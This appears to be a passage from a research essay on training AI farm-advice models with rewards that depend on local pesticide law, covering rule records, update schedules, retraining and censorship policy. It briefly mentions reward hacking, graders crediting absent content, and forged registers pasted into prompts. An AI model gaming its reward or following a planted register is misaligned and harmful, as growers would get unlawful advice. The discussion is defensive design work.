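The model doesn't need to ask where the grower is if the same advice is lawful everywhere the grower is likely to be. For example, recommending two fungicides permitted in both Spain and Ohio would earn the full 0.6 without a question.

When a question mentions no place, SafeWorld instead calls for an answer covering representative regions where the behaviour might break a law or custom. This suits someone writing a guide for tourists, but a farmer with diseased tomatoes would probably prefer a short question about location to a survey of national laws.

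For an exporter, the reward has to combine the approval rules at home with the residue limits in the export market. If Peru permits substances A, B and C on blueberries, and the United States has residue limits for B, C and D, the answer should recommend B or C, with a dose and waiting period that keep the residue within the American limit. If the two lists did not overlap, the most useful answer would compare them and explain which sprays would rule out which market.

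SafeWorld's approach would be a poor fit for an exporter who compares two legal systems to find out how to obey both. About 400 of its 2,342 test questions call for a refusal, including questions that compare two legal systems. Yin and colleagues wanted to discourage models from ranking cultures or imposing one group's rules on another.

### Why language is a poor guide

Language is the easiest clue to a user's location because every question is written in some language. But a beet grower who writes in French may farm in France, which bans the insecticide acetamiprid, or in Belgium, where EU approval allows the government to authorise it. Spanish and English are used in even more legal systems. Wang and Suresh found that models already rely on a question's language when choosing which country's rules to assume, and a reward based on language would reinforce this.

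Reward models may have the same weakness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested how well reward models recognised answers suited to ten cultures. The best one picked the right answer out of four 76.5 per cent of the time. But most of the models relied more on surface features, such as language patterns and explicit cultural labels, than on cultural content. Such a model might give a high score to an answer in fluent Spanish that begins "In Spain", even if its advice is wrong for Spain. The tests covered values, customs and idioms but not regulations, so the problem might be smaller for clear legal questions.

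The safest design gives the grader the place explicitly and uses a program to check the recommended substances. Developers can also discourage the model from guessing the place from the language by asking the same question in several languages for each place. Training would then include an English question from Spain and a Spanish question from Ohio, and a model that guessed from the language would lose points on both.

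### Training models to use local rules

Yin and colleagues built SafeWorld's database by having OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo write 100 guidelines for each of the 50 most populous countries, then adding versions for regions and ethnic groups. GPT-4-turbo and other models with access to web sources then checked the guidelines, and people recruited online reviewed them. The final database contained 7,447 cultural norms and 6,652 public policies.

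The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in a pair more likely and the worse one less likely without a separate reward model. Some of the worse answers cited the right local rule but responded inappropriately, while others responded appropriately but cited the wrong rule. Applied to pesticides, one bad answer would mention that the EU has withdrawn chlorothalonil but still recommend it to a Spanish grower, and the other would advise against it but cite an American regulation. Including both kinds should teach a model to identify the right rule and act on it.

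The trained model outperformed GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, on all three of SafeWorld's automatic measures. Human evaluators from nine countries also preferred it, with a win rate nearly 20 per cent higher. But the training and test questions came from the same database, so the results don't show how well the method works for countries or rules outside it.

The database may also contain legal errors, since a model wrote its rules from memory. To explain why they added regional rules, Yin and colleagues write that India's national law prohibits cow slaughter while some states, such as West Bengal, allow it. India has no such national law. The constitution encourages a ban, but state legislatures decide whether to pass one. Checks by models and online workers are therefore a weak substitute for an official text, particularly for establishing which level of government made a rule.

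A reward model can instead receive the relevant law along with each question. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to judge whether an answer followed the passages supplied with it. They began with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they prepared six sets of ten passages, only three of which included the passage with the answer.

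Four language models answered every question using each set, producing 2,400 answers, which another model then labelled. When the necessary passage was present, the researchers ranked any attempt to answer above a refusal, and compared attempts first by whether the passages supported them, then by correctness and completeness. When the passage was missing, they ranked a refusal above any attempt. This produced 1,220 pairs for training and testing.

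Reward models trained mostly on this Victorian material also became 16.2 percentage points more accurate at judging answers on a test about US housing statutes. Victorian criminal law doesn't help answer questions about American housing law, so the improvement suggests that the reward models had learned to rely more on the supplied text. That would help with the problem Lee and colleagues found, where graders favored what they had learned in training over the reference they were given.

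The method was sensitive to the choice of training pairs. Many reward models had favoured short answers regardless of quality, and balancing the lengths in the training pairs made them substantially more accurate. The tests measured whether a reward model picked the better of two answers, so they don't show how a language model would behave after training on the reward model's scores.

The distracting passages in the training set also came from the same Victorian book as the correct ones. A reward model could therefore learn to reject an irrelevant passage without learning to reject a relevant one from the wrong country. For pesticides, developers should include pairs in which the supplied text is the American label for chlorothalonil and the grower is in Spain. The better answer would not rely on the label.

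### Keeping one country's reward from affecting another

A reward that varies by place may still change a model's answers in other places. OpenAI rewarded mentions of goblins in one personality, and the mentions spread beyond it. Similarly, rewarding a model for suggesting chlorothalonil to growers in Ohio could make it suggest the chemical more often to growers in Spain.

Training on the same question from both Ohio and Spain should reduce this risk. Recommending chlorothalonil more often everywhere would raise the score for Ohio and lower it for Spain, so the model could improve both scores only by using the location or by choosing something lawful in both places. The goblin reward applied only to responses with the Nerdy instructions, so it never penalized mentions of goblins in other responses.

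Nobody appears to have tested this for pesticide rules. Developers could check for leakage by leaving a few countries out of training and measuring whether advice for them became less lawful. They could also train a separate set of parameters for each country, but would then have to maintain many versions, and a grower routed to the wrong version would consistently get the wrong advice.

### Checking the register at answer time

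Existing farm-advice systems mostly enforce local rules after training, while preparing an answer. In Pezego-HITL, a program turns a farmer's question into a database query about pesticides in the region, and a model uses the results to draft advice. The system then checks the draft against the database's rules on registration, growth stage and dose. A local farm adviser reviews it before the farmer receives it.

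Li and colleagues report that the full system gave fully compliant answers in 94 per cent of their simulated cases, compared with 83 per cent with database access alone. With a small open model, the full system reached 86 per cent.

To save time, Pezego-HITL also stores advice that experts have approved and reuses it for similar questions. The crop, pest and growth stage must match exactly, but the location contributes only part of a similarity score:

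$$s = 0.6\,s_{\text{place}} + 0.4\,s_{\text{description}}$$

The system reuses the advice if $s$ is at least 0.83. With a location score of 0.75 and a description score of 0.95, $s$ is exactly 0.83, so advice approved for one area can reach a farmer in another. This may matter little within Ghana, where growers share a national register. A service covering several countries would need the country to match exactly, as the crop does.

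KrishokTech makes a narrower check. It removes doses that official Bangladeshi guidance does not support, and in a test it caught 114 of 118 deliberate errors. It doesn't look up every chemical's legal status, and its developers don't claim that it does.

Checks at answer time work with any model and can use the latest register, but they don't change what the model tends to write. If a model keeps recommending chlorothalonil to Spanish growers, the check has to catch it every time, and a company that uses the same model without the check gets the unlawful advice. A place-dependent reward could reduce the number of unlawful drafts. The check and the reward also need much of the same software, since a program that can reject an unlawful draft can score one during training.

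### Which laws a model should follow

There are good reasons to use the law as the standard for pesticides. A regulator has seen safety data that neither the farmer nor the AI developer has, and the farmer pays the fine for breaking the law. A developer that replaced the register with its own ethical judgement would have to decide how much harm to bees is acceptable to save a beet crop, and European governments disagree about that.

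The same argument is much weaker for a law that forbids criticism of the government. A reward that favoured "whatever is lawful in the user's country" would teach a model to follow both laws.

A pesticide rule restricts what a farmer may do, so a model can help by describing the rule accurately. Following a censorship rule, however, means withholding information, because the rule restricts what the model itself may tell people. Developers can reward accurate statements about both kinds of rule. For example, a model could correctly explain that a country punishes criticism of its ruler and still discuss the criticism.

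OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out the company's position on what may vary between countries. OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporated the local curriculum, and exploring similar projects elsewhere. In products it offers directly to consumers, localisation may affect language and tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected response must say what type of information was removed and why, and must identify anything added.

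A pesticide reward that depends on the place seems compatible with this policy. Spanish and American growers would get different recommendations, but the facts behind them would be the same for everyone. A grower in Ohio who asked about Spain should get the same answer as a grower in Spain.

The policy is less clear about censorship. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out localisation that overrides any principle above the level of a "guideline", the weakest kind of instruction, "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government could therefore try to change ChatGPT's behaviour by passing a law. If the law required omissions, users would learn that something was missing but not what, and enough omissions could change the balance of an answer even if every remaining sentence were true.

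Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, published the same day as OpenAI's policy, that the company was working on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. This version might include content restrictions, and one person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. Ordinary ChatGPT would remain available there, with notices where Emirati law prohibited content. Albergotti gave the hypothetical example of a user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content and gets a message that the request is illegal there.

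Albergotti doubts that governments can control AI models as they have controlled social media, because people can remove a model's restrictions or run an unrestricted one on their own devices. These workarounds might limit the effect of a censorship rule, but they do little to protect people who use the official version and don't know that alternatives exist.

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a serious concern for a company with so many users. But following every local law is also a moral choice, and it gives the most influence to the governments that pass the most laws about speech.

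The company revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions, the principles that contain the exception for legal compliance did not change. The explanation of the strictest rules, which neither users nor developers can override, now puts more emphasis on not breaking applicable laws. Mowshowitz calls this change bad but limited, because most of the same elements appear in both versions. In an earlier commentary, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Mowshowitz objected that a rule against promoting or facilitating illegal activity did not reflect American law.

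The new version also adds a default of following relevant social norms. These are harder to look up than laws because no register lists them, and people in the same town may disagree about them. A reward for following them would have to rely on a grader's impression of local custom, so it would have the weaknesses that Zhang, Chen and colleagues found.

A company that decides to comply with a speech law can confine a filter or an instruction to one country more easily than it can confine a reward, as the Chinese restrictions in some Japanese models illustrate. Albergotti reports that OpenAI adapts models to local markets through post-training, which can change a model's parameters. A separate Emirati version would limit the spread of restrictions, as long as nobody trained another model on its answers.

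## Keeping the rules in a reward up to date

A reward that accounts for the grower's country still gives wrong scores if its copy of that country's register is out of date. Developers therefore have to keep checking the grader's rules. They also have to update the model, because correcting the reward does not change the trained parameters.

### How quickly a list goes out of date

Suppose a reward contains $n$ rules, each with the same yearly chance $c$ of changing, and that the rules change independently. The chance that at least one is outdated after $t$ years is

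$$1-(1-c)^{nt}$$

If a reward contains ten rules, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of changing each year, the chance that at least one has changed is 40 per cent after one year and 79 per cent after three.

The 5 per cent is an assumption, and the real rate depends on what counts as a change. COLEAD's *Yearly review 2025* counts 97 changes to EU pesticide approvals that year. The campaign network PAN Europe lists 422 approved active substances, so there was nearly one change for every four substances. Most changes only moved an expiry date, though. Of the 43 changes that COLEAD singles out as important to its exporters, 37 extended an approval so that the authorities could finish a review, and only two ended an approval.

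A list of names like Agri-R1's becomes outdated when an approval ends, not when its expiry date moves. Fructidor's trade-press article *EU pesticide review update signals changes for fresh produce suppliers* names six substances whose EU approvals expired between December 2024 and October 2025. COLEAD's 2025 review lists 13 withdrawals and expiries for Great Britain, which has run its own approvals since January 2021. The table applies these rates to a list of ten names. The British rate assumes that Great Britain approves about as many substances as the EU.

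| Basis for the rate | Yearly rate | At least one of ten outdated after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 5% | 40% | 79% |
| Six expired EU approvals | 1.4% | 13% | 35% |
| Thirteen lost British approvals | 3.1% | 27% | 61% |

The EU rate is probably too low. Fructidor's article does not present its six names as a complete list, and PAN Europe complains in *More delay in EU’s protection against hazardous pesticides* (2026) that the EU's meetings on pesticides had been stalled for over a year.

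An average rate can also be misleading for a particular list. Between 2018 and 2020, the EU decided to end its approval of four of the eight synthetic fungicides printed in Agri-R1's list. Rules also don't change independently, since regulators often decide on related substances together. This makes a change in any one year less likely, but when one happens, more entries become wrong at once.

Legal answers also go out of date unevenly. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) checked the citations in 78,361 published answers to questions about Vietnamese law and found that 36 per cent cited at least one law no longer in force. The share was 59 per cent for answers from 2016, 57 per cent for 2023 and 16 per cent for 2026. Most of the outdated answers cited a law that was in force when they were written. One answer, from 1 January 2025, correctly quoted the law on a father's leave after a caesarean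 birth, but six months later a new law replaced that one.

### What a rule record contains

If a list contains only names, a reviewer can't tell when an entry needs checking. A rule record also contains the rule's subject, place and status, the dates when it takes effect and expires, its source, and the date when someone last checked it.

The subject should include the act as well as the substance, because selling a fungicide, spraying it on tomatoes and leaving traces of it on exported beans can each have different rules. The place should be just as specific. In 2025 Great Britain withdrew its approval of the fungicide benalaxyl-M, while COLEAD's *EU and GB approval changes (January-March 2025)* gives September 2027 as the expiry date in the EU. A record marked "EU" covered an English grower in 2019 but no longer does. It still covers a grower in Northern Ireland, where EU approvals apply,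 so "United Kingdom" is too broad a label for Great Britain's rules.

The status needs more values than "permitted" and "banned", including "existing stocks only", "temporary exemption" and "unknown". *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), which tests language models on changing law, distinguishes seven ways in which one legal act can affect another. A program that searches only for the word "repealed" would miss a later act that repeals an earlier one without mentioning it, for example by setting a new threshold, or a correction that replaces a wrong figure in the official text.

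The rules in a reward should come from the legal act itself, since summaries can differ. A notice by Mörsberger for the laboratory group Agrolab gives 4 January 2021 as the end of EU approval for the fungicide mancozeb, while COLEAD describes mancozeb as unapproved from 5 January. A one-day difference rarely matters to a farmer, but a program that compares dates has to use one date or the other.

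### When the rule changed and when the system learned of it

A record also needs the date it entered the system. Suppose a developer learned on 1 March 2021 that mancozeb's approval had ended on 4 January. Any training between those dates used the wrong status, but the developer can't see this from a record that contains only the January date. If the record contains only the March date, the grader will treat mancozeb as approved when it scores a question about February. With both dates, the developer can score the question correctly and find every training run that used the old rule.

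For a question about date $t$, a training run on date $s$ should use the record that satisfies

$$\text{valid from} \le t < \text{valid to} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{recorded on} \le s$$

To reconstruct an old run, the developer sets $s$ to the date of that run. This works only if the system adds a new record for each change and keeps the old one. COLEAD's notice from early 2025, for example, gives 31 May 2026 as the expiry date of the EU's approval of the insecticide milbemectin. By the end of 2025, the EU had renewed the approval until November 2040. If the new date had overwritten the old one, nobody could tell from the record which date a run in April 2025 had used.

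A system can also receive notice of a rule change before it takes effect, and the reward should keep using the old rule until then. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* found 4,817 answers that were published before a law they cited took effect.

Developers can draw on existing formats for this. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) mentions LegalRuleML, a 2011 format for writing legal rules that computers can process. It stores separate times for when a rule is in force, when it has effect and when it applies.

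Expired records remain useful because some questions are about the past. A grower disputing a fine for spraying in 2021, for example, needs the law as it stood then. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) builds such questions from German statutes, so that applying the current text gives the wrong answer. In *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, supplying the text in force at the time raised models' scores by 0.79 points out of ten on questions about repealed laws, compared with 0.25 on questions about amended ones. A model that searches only an index of current law cannot find repealed laws.

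### Letting unchecked entries expire

Under expiry by default, a record stops affecting the reward if nobody has checked it for a set time. An old rule then cannot stay in force just because a developer left the project or forgot about the list.

The interval can follow from the rate of change. If rules change at a yearly rate $c$ and the developer accepts a chance $\epsilon$ that any one record is wrong, the longest interval between checks, in years, is

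$$d = \frac{\ln(1-\epsilon)}{\ln(1-c)}$$

With a 5 per cent yearly rate and a tolerance of 1 per cent, the interval is about 72 days. With the EU rate of 1.4 per cent, it is a little over eight months. Records for substances under review should have shorter intervals because they are more likely than average to change.

Covering eight fungicides on ten crops in 20 places would take 1,600 records. Checking each one every 72 days means about 8,100 checks a year, or about 400 hours of work at three minutes per check. A program could compare most records with the official registers and pass only the differences to a person. It should update a record's "last checked" date only after it has successfully read the register. Otherwise, a failed download could leave outdated rules in use indefinitely.

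Expiry also discards many correct rules. At the EU rate, about 69 of every 70 records would still be right after a year without checks, but all 70 would stop affecting the reward. The model would then get less training on specific advice. Developers who lose too much training this way can check records more often, but extending the expiry date without checking would let outdated rules keep affecting the reward.

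An expired record should count as "unknown". If the reward treated it as "not permitted", the model would learn to avoid a lawful product because a reviewer was late. If an expired ban disappeared, the grader might treat the product as allowed.

Shah and colleagues tested what graders do when a record is incomplete. They used 48 internet standards that newer standards had replaced, and asked graders whether an answer cited a standard that was still current. The graders saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards. With a correct record of replacements, the graders caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, which then listed 24 replaced standards as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 errors each grader caught.

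| Grader | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every grader did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. When the record's wording was changed from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded", the graders still missed outdated standards that they had caught without the record. Warning them that the record might omit replacements worked much better for three of the four graders, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5, for instance, wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced, compared with none when it relied on the record.

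The test covers one kind of document and only 24 gaps. Its graders could also see the newer standard, while a grader checking pesticide advice might not have access to one. Still, the test suggests that a lapsed record should carry an explicit note such as "not checked since March 2026". If a program handles the lookup, it should also remove the rule from the score, since a grader may ignore the note.

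### Mancozeb's withdrawal, record by record

Mancozeb, one of the fungicides on Agri-R1's list, shows why one substance needs several records. In December 2020 the Commission published Regulation 2020/2087, which refused to renew mancozeb's approval. According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the decision came before the approval was due to expire on 31 January 2021. A developer who had planned the next check for the end of January would have had the wrong EU status for almost four weeks.

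Farmers could still use mancozeb for a time after its approval ended. Member states had until 4 July 2021 to withdraw product authorisations, and could then allow a grace period for existing stocks until 4 January 2022 at the latest. The table shows what the records for one member state would contain. The exact dates in the middle two rows depend on that state's decisions.

| Period | Status of mancozeb products | Advice a reward should favour |
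|---|---|---|
| Before 4 January 2021 | Authorised for listed crops | Mancozeb is an option on those crops |
| From 4 January 2021 until the state withdraws authorisation | Still authorised, although EU approval has ended | Mancozeb is lawful for now, but the grower should plan a replacement |
| From withdrawal until the grace period ends | Existing stocks only | The grower may finish a product already on the farm if the state allows it |
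| After the grace period, by 4 January 2022 at the latest | Not authorised | Another treatment |

During the grace period, the right answer depends on whether the grower already has the product. A reward with only "permitted" and "banned" would train the model either to encourage growers to look for a product that is leaving the market or to tell them that their lawful stocks are illegal. A state may also set different final dates for selling and using a product, so sale and use need separate records.

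Residue limits need their own record too. COLEAD explains that the EU normally lowers the limit to the smallest detectable amount once the grace period ends, which in most cases stops exporters from using the substance on crops for the EU. Mancozeb did not follow that timetable. Mörsberger expected its limit to fall only after the other fungicides in its chemical family had also lost their authorisation. If the system had calculated the new limit's start date from the end of the grace period, it would have given exporters a rule that did not yet exist.

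End dates for EU pesticide approvals may soon become rarer. Even a renewed approval now lasts at most 15 years, and in November 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission may not extend approvals automatically or systematically while reviews are pending (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025)). The Commission has proposed open-ended approval for most substances (Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances*). Member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 30 September 2026, and talks with the European Parliament were to follow (The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026)). If the proposal becomes law, many records will have no "valid to" date to prompt a check, so the date of the last check will matter more.

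### Retraining the model on the corrected reward

After correcting the records, the developer still has a model trained on the old ones. The table compares three ways to update its answers.

| Method | When a new rule affects answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the corrected reward | After the next training run | The developer must repeat it and check that the old habit is gone |
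| Supply the current rule with each question | As soon as the records change | The model may answer from memory instead |
| Train on varied rules, then supply the current one | As soon as the records change | The model may also follow a false or outdated text |

Retraining is the only one of the three that can change how the model answers when no rule is supplied. Because a rewarded habit can survive further training, it may be better to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the outdated rule entered the reward. The "recorded on" dates help identify that checkpoint. A developer could repeat the training run every few months for a small model like Agri-R1, but could hardly do so for a frontier model.

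No study appears to have measured retraining after a real change in the law. The closest evidence is research on rubrics that change during training, and its findings conflict on whether a developer can simply start again with the newest rubric.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) alternated between training a medical model and revising its rubric. They then retrained the original model on the final rubric alone. This raised its score on the accuracy part of HealthBench's hardest questions from 8.83 to 9.04, while the full method reached 13.02. On a test about dental X-rays, the score rose from 20.59 to 21.78, while the full method reached 26.35. Retraining on the final rubric therefore produced only 5.0 and 20.7 per cent of the full method's gains. Ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric did better, scoring 10.56 and 23.18. Fan and Yoon suggest that the sequence of revisions matters, because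 criteria that suit the end of training may be less helpful at the start.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, got almost the opposite result with a different system. On a test of graduate-level science, the untrained model scored 35.0 per cent, a model trained on the frozen final rubric scored 40.9, and one trained with continuous revision scored 41.2. The final rubric alone produced about 95 per cent of the gain. Fan and Yoon trained only once with each setting, so chance could explain some of the disagreement. Both studies measured the general quality of answers, so they do not show how well retraining replaces one legal rule with another. These results are a reason to test a retrained farming model on diagnosis and safety as well as on pesticide law.

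### Rubrics that revise themselves

The three 2026 systems below revise their own rubrics in response to the model's progress in training. None of them checks whether an outside rule has changed, so their rubrics can still become outdated.

| System | What triggers a revision | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| MetaRubric | Errors in the model's answers | Wording and weights, but not the original requirements |
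| AMARIS | Patterns in current and past answers, such as reward hacking or criteria that have become too easy | Any criterion or weight |
| ARBOR | A criterion stops separating answers or stops agreeing with the reference answers | The set of active criteria |

MetaRubric addresses graders that give credit for missing content. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a heart procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model mentions only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met. When Fan and Yoon deleted the required content from 1,000 answers, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. MetaRubric rewrites vague criteria to prevent this, but a reviewing step rejects any revision that alters the original requirement. It would therefore clarify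 an outdated criterion, such as one that requires mancozeb, without updating it.

AMARIS can revise criteria more freely. A language model reads reports on the answers, searches a memory of earlier reports and rubric changes, and can then create, delete, merge or reweight criteria. It could delete an outdated rule if its training had covered the current law, but AMARIS has no step for checking the law. A developer could add one by sending register changes to the memory. AMARIS already stores each revision with the history behind it, which would help a developer reconstruct what a given training run had rewarded. Running the revisions alongside training added only about 5 per cent to the total time.

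*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models that search for information. It drops a scoring criterion as "stale" if the criterion repeatedly gives similar scores to all the answers in a group, or if its scores no longer rise and fall with the answers' correctness. Neither test checks whether the rule behind the criterion is out of date. Correctness means agreement with a reference answer, so if an outdated reference recommends mancozeb, a criterion favouring mancozeb will keep passing the second test. ARBOR would drop the criterion once every answer recommended mancozeb, but by then the model would have fully learned the outdated rule.

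### Supplying the current rule with each question

A model can follow a new rule without retraining if a program looks up the rule and puts it in the prompt. In the Ghanaian pest-advice study, models gave better advice when they received regional pesticide rules this way. *Case as Judge* (2026) applies the same idea to content moderation, where a system retrieves similar past cases and follows their outcomes. When the policy changes, moderators edit the library of cases without retraining the model.

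The method fails if the model answers from memory instead of from the prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with prompts that contradicted well-known facts. One prompt, for example, said that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for Poland's capital. Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the remembered answer 24 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 7 per cent for company founders and headquarters to 58 per cent for official languages. Some rates were low because smaller models had never learned the fact. Larger models relied on memory more often.

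The wording of the question made a large difference, changing the share of answers given from memory by 95 percentage points in one model. All 31 models were more likely to follow the supplied information when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the bare false statement. A lookup should therefore probably return a short extract from the register, with its source and date, not just "mancozeb: no".

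Newer commercial models follow supplied text more reliably. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked models 450 factual questions, each with a sentence that gave a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 per cent. When the models answered from memory before seeing the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 per cent. Models were also less likely to accept the new text when it contradicted a well-known fact. In this second condition, Llama 4 Maverick accepted it for 84.6 per cent of the most obscure subjects but only 53.8 per cent of the best known.

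This suggests that a system giving pesticide advice should look up the register before the model drafts an answer. If the model drafts first and the register then contradicts it, the model is more likely to keep its original answer. Models may be especially likely to keep recommending old, widely used products such as mancozeb, because so much text recommends them. A reward that favoured mancozeb could strengthen this preference, but neither study tested models trained this way.

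### Training models to follow the rule they are given

In 2024, OpenAI published a safety method called rule-based rewards. It used short statements about an answer, for example that a refusal included an apology or sounded judgemental. A grader model estimated which statements were true, and a weighted combination of its estimates became part of the reward. Developers could change a rule by editing the statements and weights instead of collecting new human comparisons, but they still had to train the model on the revised reward.

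Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced for its o-series reasoning models, trained the model to recall the relevant parts of a written safety policy and reason about them. OpenAI generated examples in which a model reasoned from the policy, then removed the policy from the prompts before training on the examples. The trained model doesn't need a long policy supplied with every question, but it recalls the version it learned, so changing the policy requires more training.

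Later classifiers take the policy as input each time they are used. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) list OpenAI's GPT OSS Safeguard as one example and describe their own, a nine-billion-parameter model that decides whether a text breaks a written policy. To make it follow even unusual policies, they trained it on policies that contradict one another. The same post might break a strict policy on hate speech and comply with a permissive one, so a model that ignored the policy and judged how offensive the post seemed would get one of the two cases wrong.

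CoPE's developers started with a moderate policy for each subject and wrote four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects, they also made small changes to the definitions in each version. This produced roughly 15 to 25 policies for the same set of texts. They held back some texts and some policies for testing. On a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms, CoPE scored 91 per cent on hate speech, compared with 87 per cent for GPT-4o. On harassment, CoPE scored only 73 per cent, although GPT-4o did much worse.

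Other developers have since used similar training. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs each training image with one policy that should block it and another that should allow it, and adds policies used only in training so that the model cannot memorise which policy leads to which answer. *Shieldstral* (2026) pairs the same text with two closely related categories, only one of which fits.

The same approach could work for farming advice. A developer would invent countries, write a register for each that permits a different set of fungicides on tomatoes, and place one register in every prompt. Suppose each register permits a random half of the fungicides the model can name. The place-dependent reward gives up to 0.6 points for lawful recommendations, so a model that always named its usual products would average 0.3, whatever those products were. A model that chose from the register could earn the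 full 0.6 every time, so training would reward using the register instead of a fixed list.

The invented registers should change only what is permitted. If they also changed which diseases a fungicide treats, the model might learn to distrust sound agronomy. Some prompts should contain an expired register or none at all, and for these the reward function should favor answers that refer the grower to the official register. Otherwise, the model would get no practice at handling a failed lookup.

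A model trained to follow any register it receives will also follow a forged one. Fouilhé and colleagues describe the general conflict, in which users want models to accept new facts but resist false information planted in a prompt. The system should therefore take the register from a trusted program and treat a list pasted by a user as unverified. Nobody appears to have tested contradictory registers on models that write advice, as a farming model must. CoPE, PolicyShiftGuard and Shieldstral instead return a verdict on existing content.

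### Norms that have no register

Rule records work less well for unwritten norms, such as how directly a model should criticise a user's work, because these norms have no official text to cite and rarely have a starting date. For example, the assumption that remote work is unprofessional weakened over months, and faster in some workplaces than in others.

*LiSA* (2026) describes a system that learns such norms from reported mistakes. It turns similar reports into a general statement, such as that professionals in confidential roles may still share public information. It stores each statement with the reports behind it and counts of how many support or contradict it. When similar cases have different right answers, it adds narrower rules. The stored reports give an unwritten norm something like a source field, and a rising number of contradictions could prompt a review. But the system depends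 on people reporting mistakes, and users who find an answer old-fashioned may never report it.

Nobody appears to have established who should review these norms or how often. The developer's staff are a poor choice on their own, because they may share the assumptions of whoever wrote the reward. A better panel would be made up of people who live in the place concerned and know the setting, with new members at each review. A developer could start with a yearly review and hold one sooner if complaints increased or graders disagreed more often.

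The panel has to be fairly large to detect gradual change. Suppose 80 per cent of people considered an answer appropriate last year and 65 per cent do now. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that drop reliably takes about 135 people in each year, and a panel of ten could easily miss it.

Chakrabarti and colleagues offer a useful test for whether a norm belongs in a reward. They used a policy for training only after two differently worded versions of it produced nearly the same labels, scoring at least 0.9 on their measure of agreement. They acknowledge that highly subjective subjects may not reach that score. If a panel cannot agree on how to apply a norm, the developer can leave it out of the reward and let users state their preference in the conversation.
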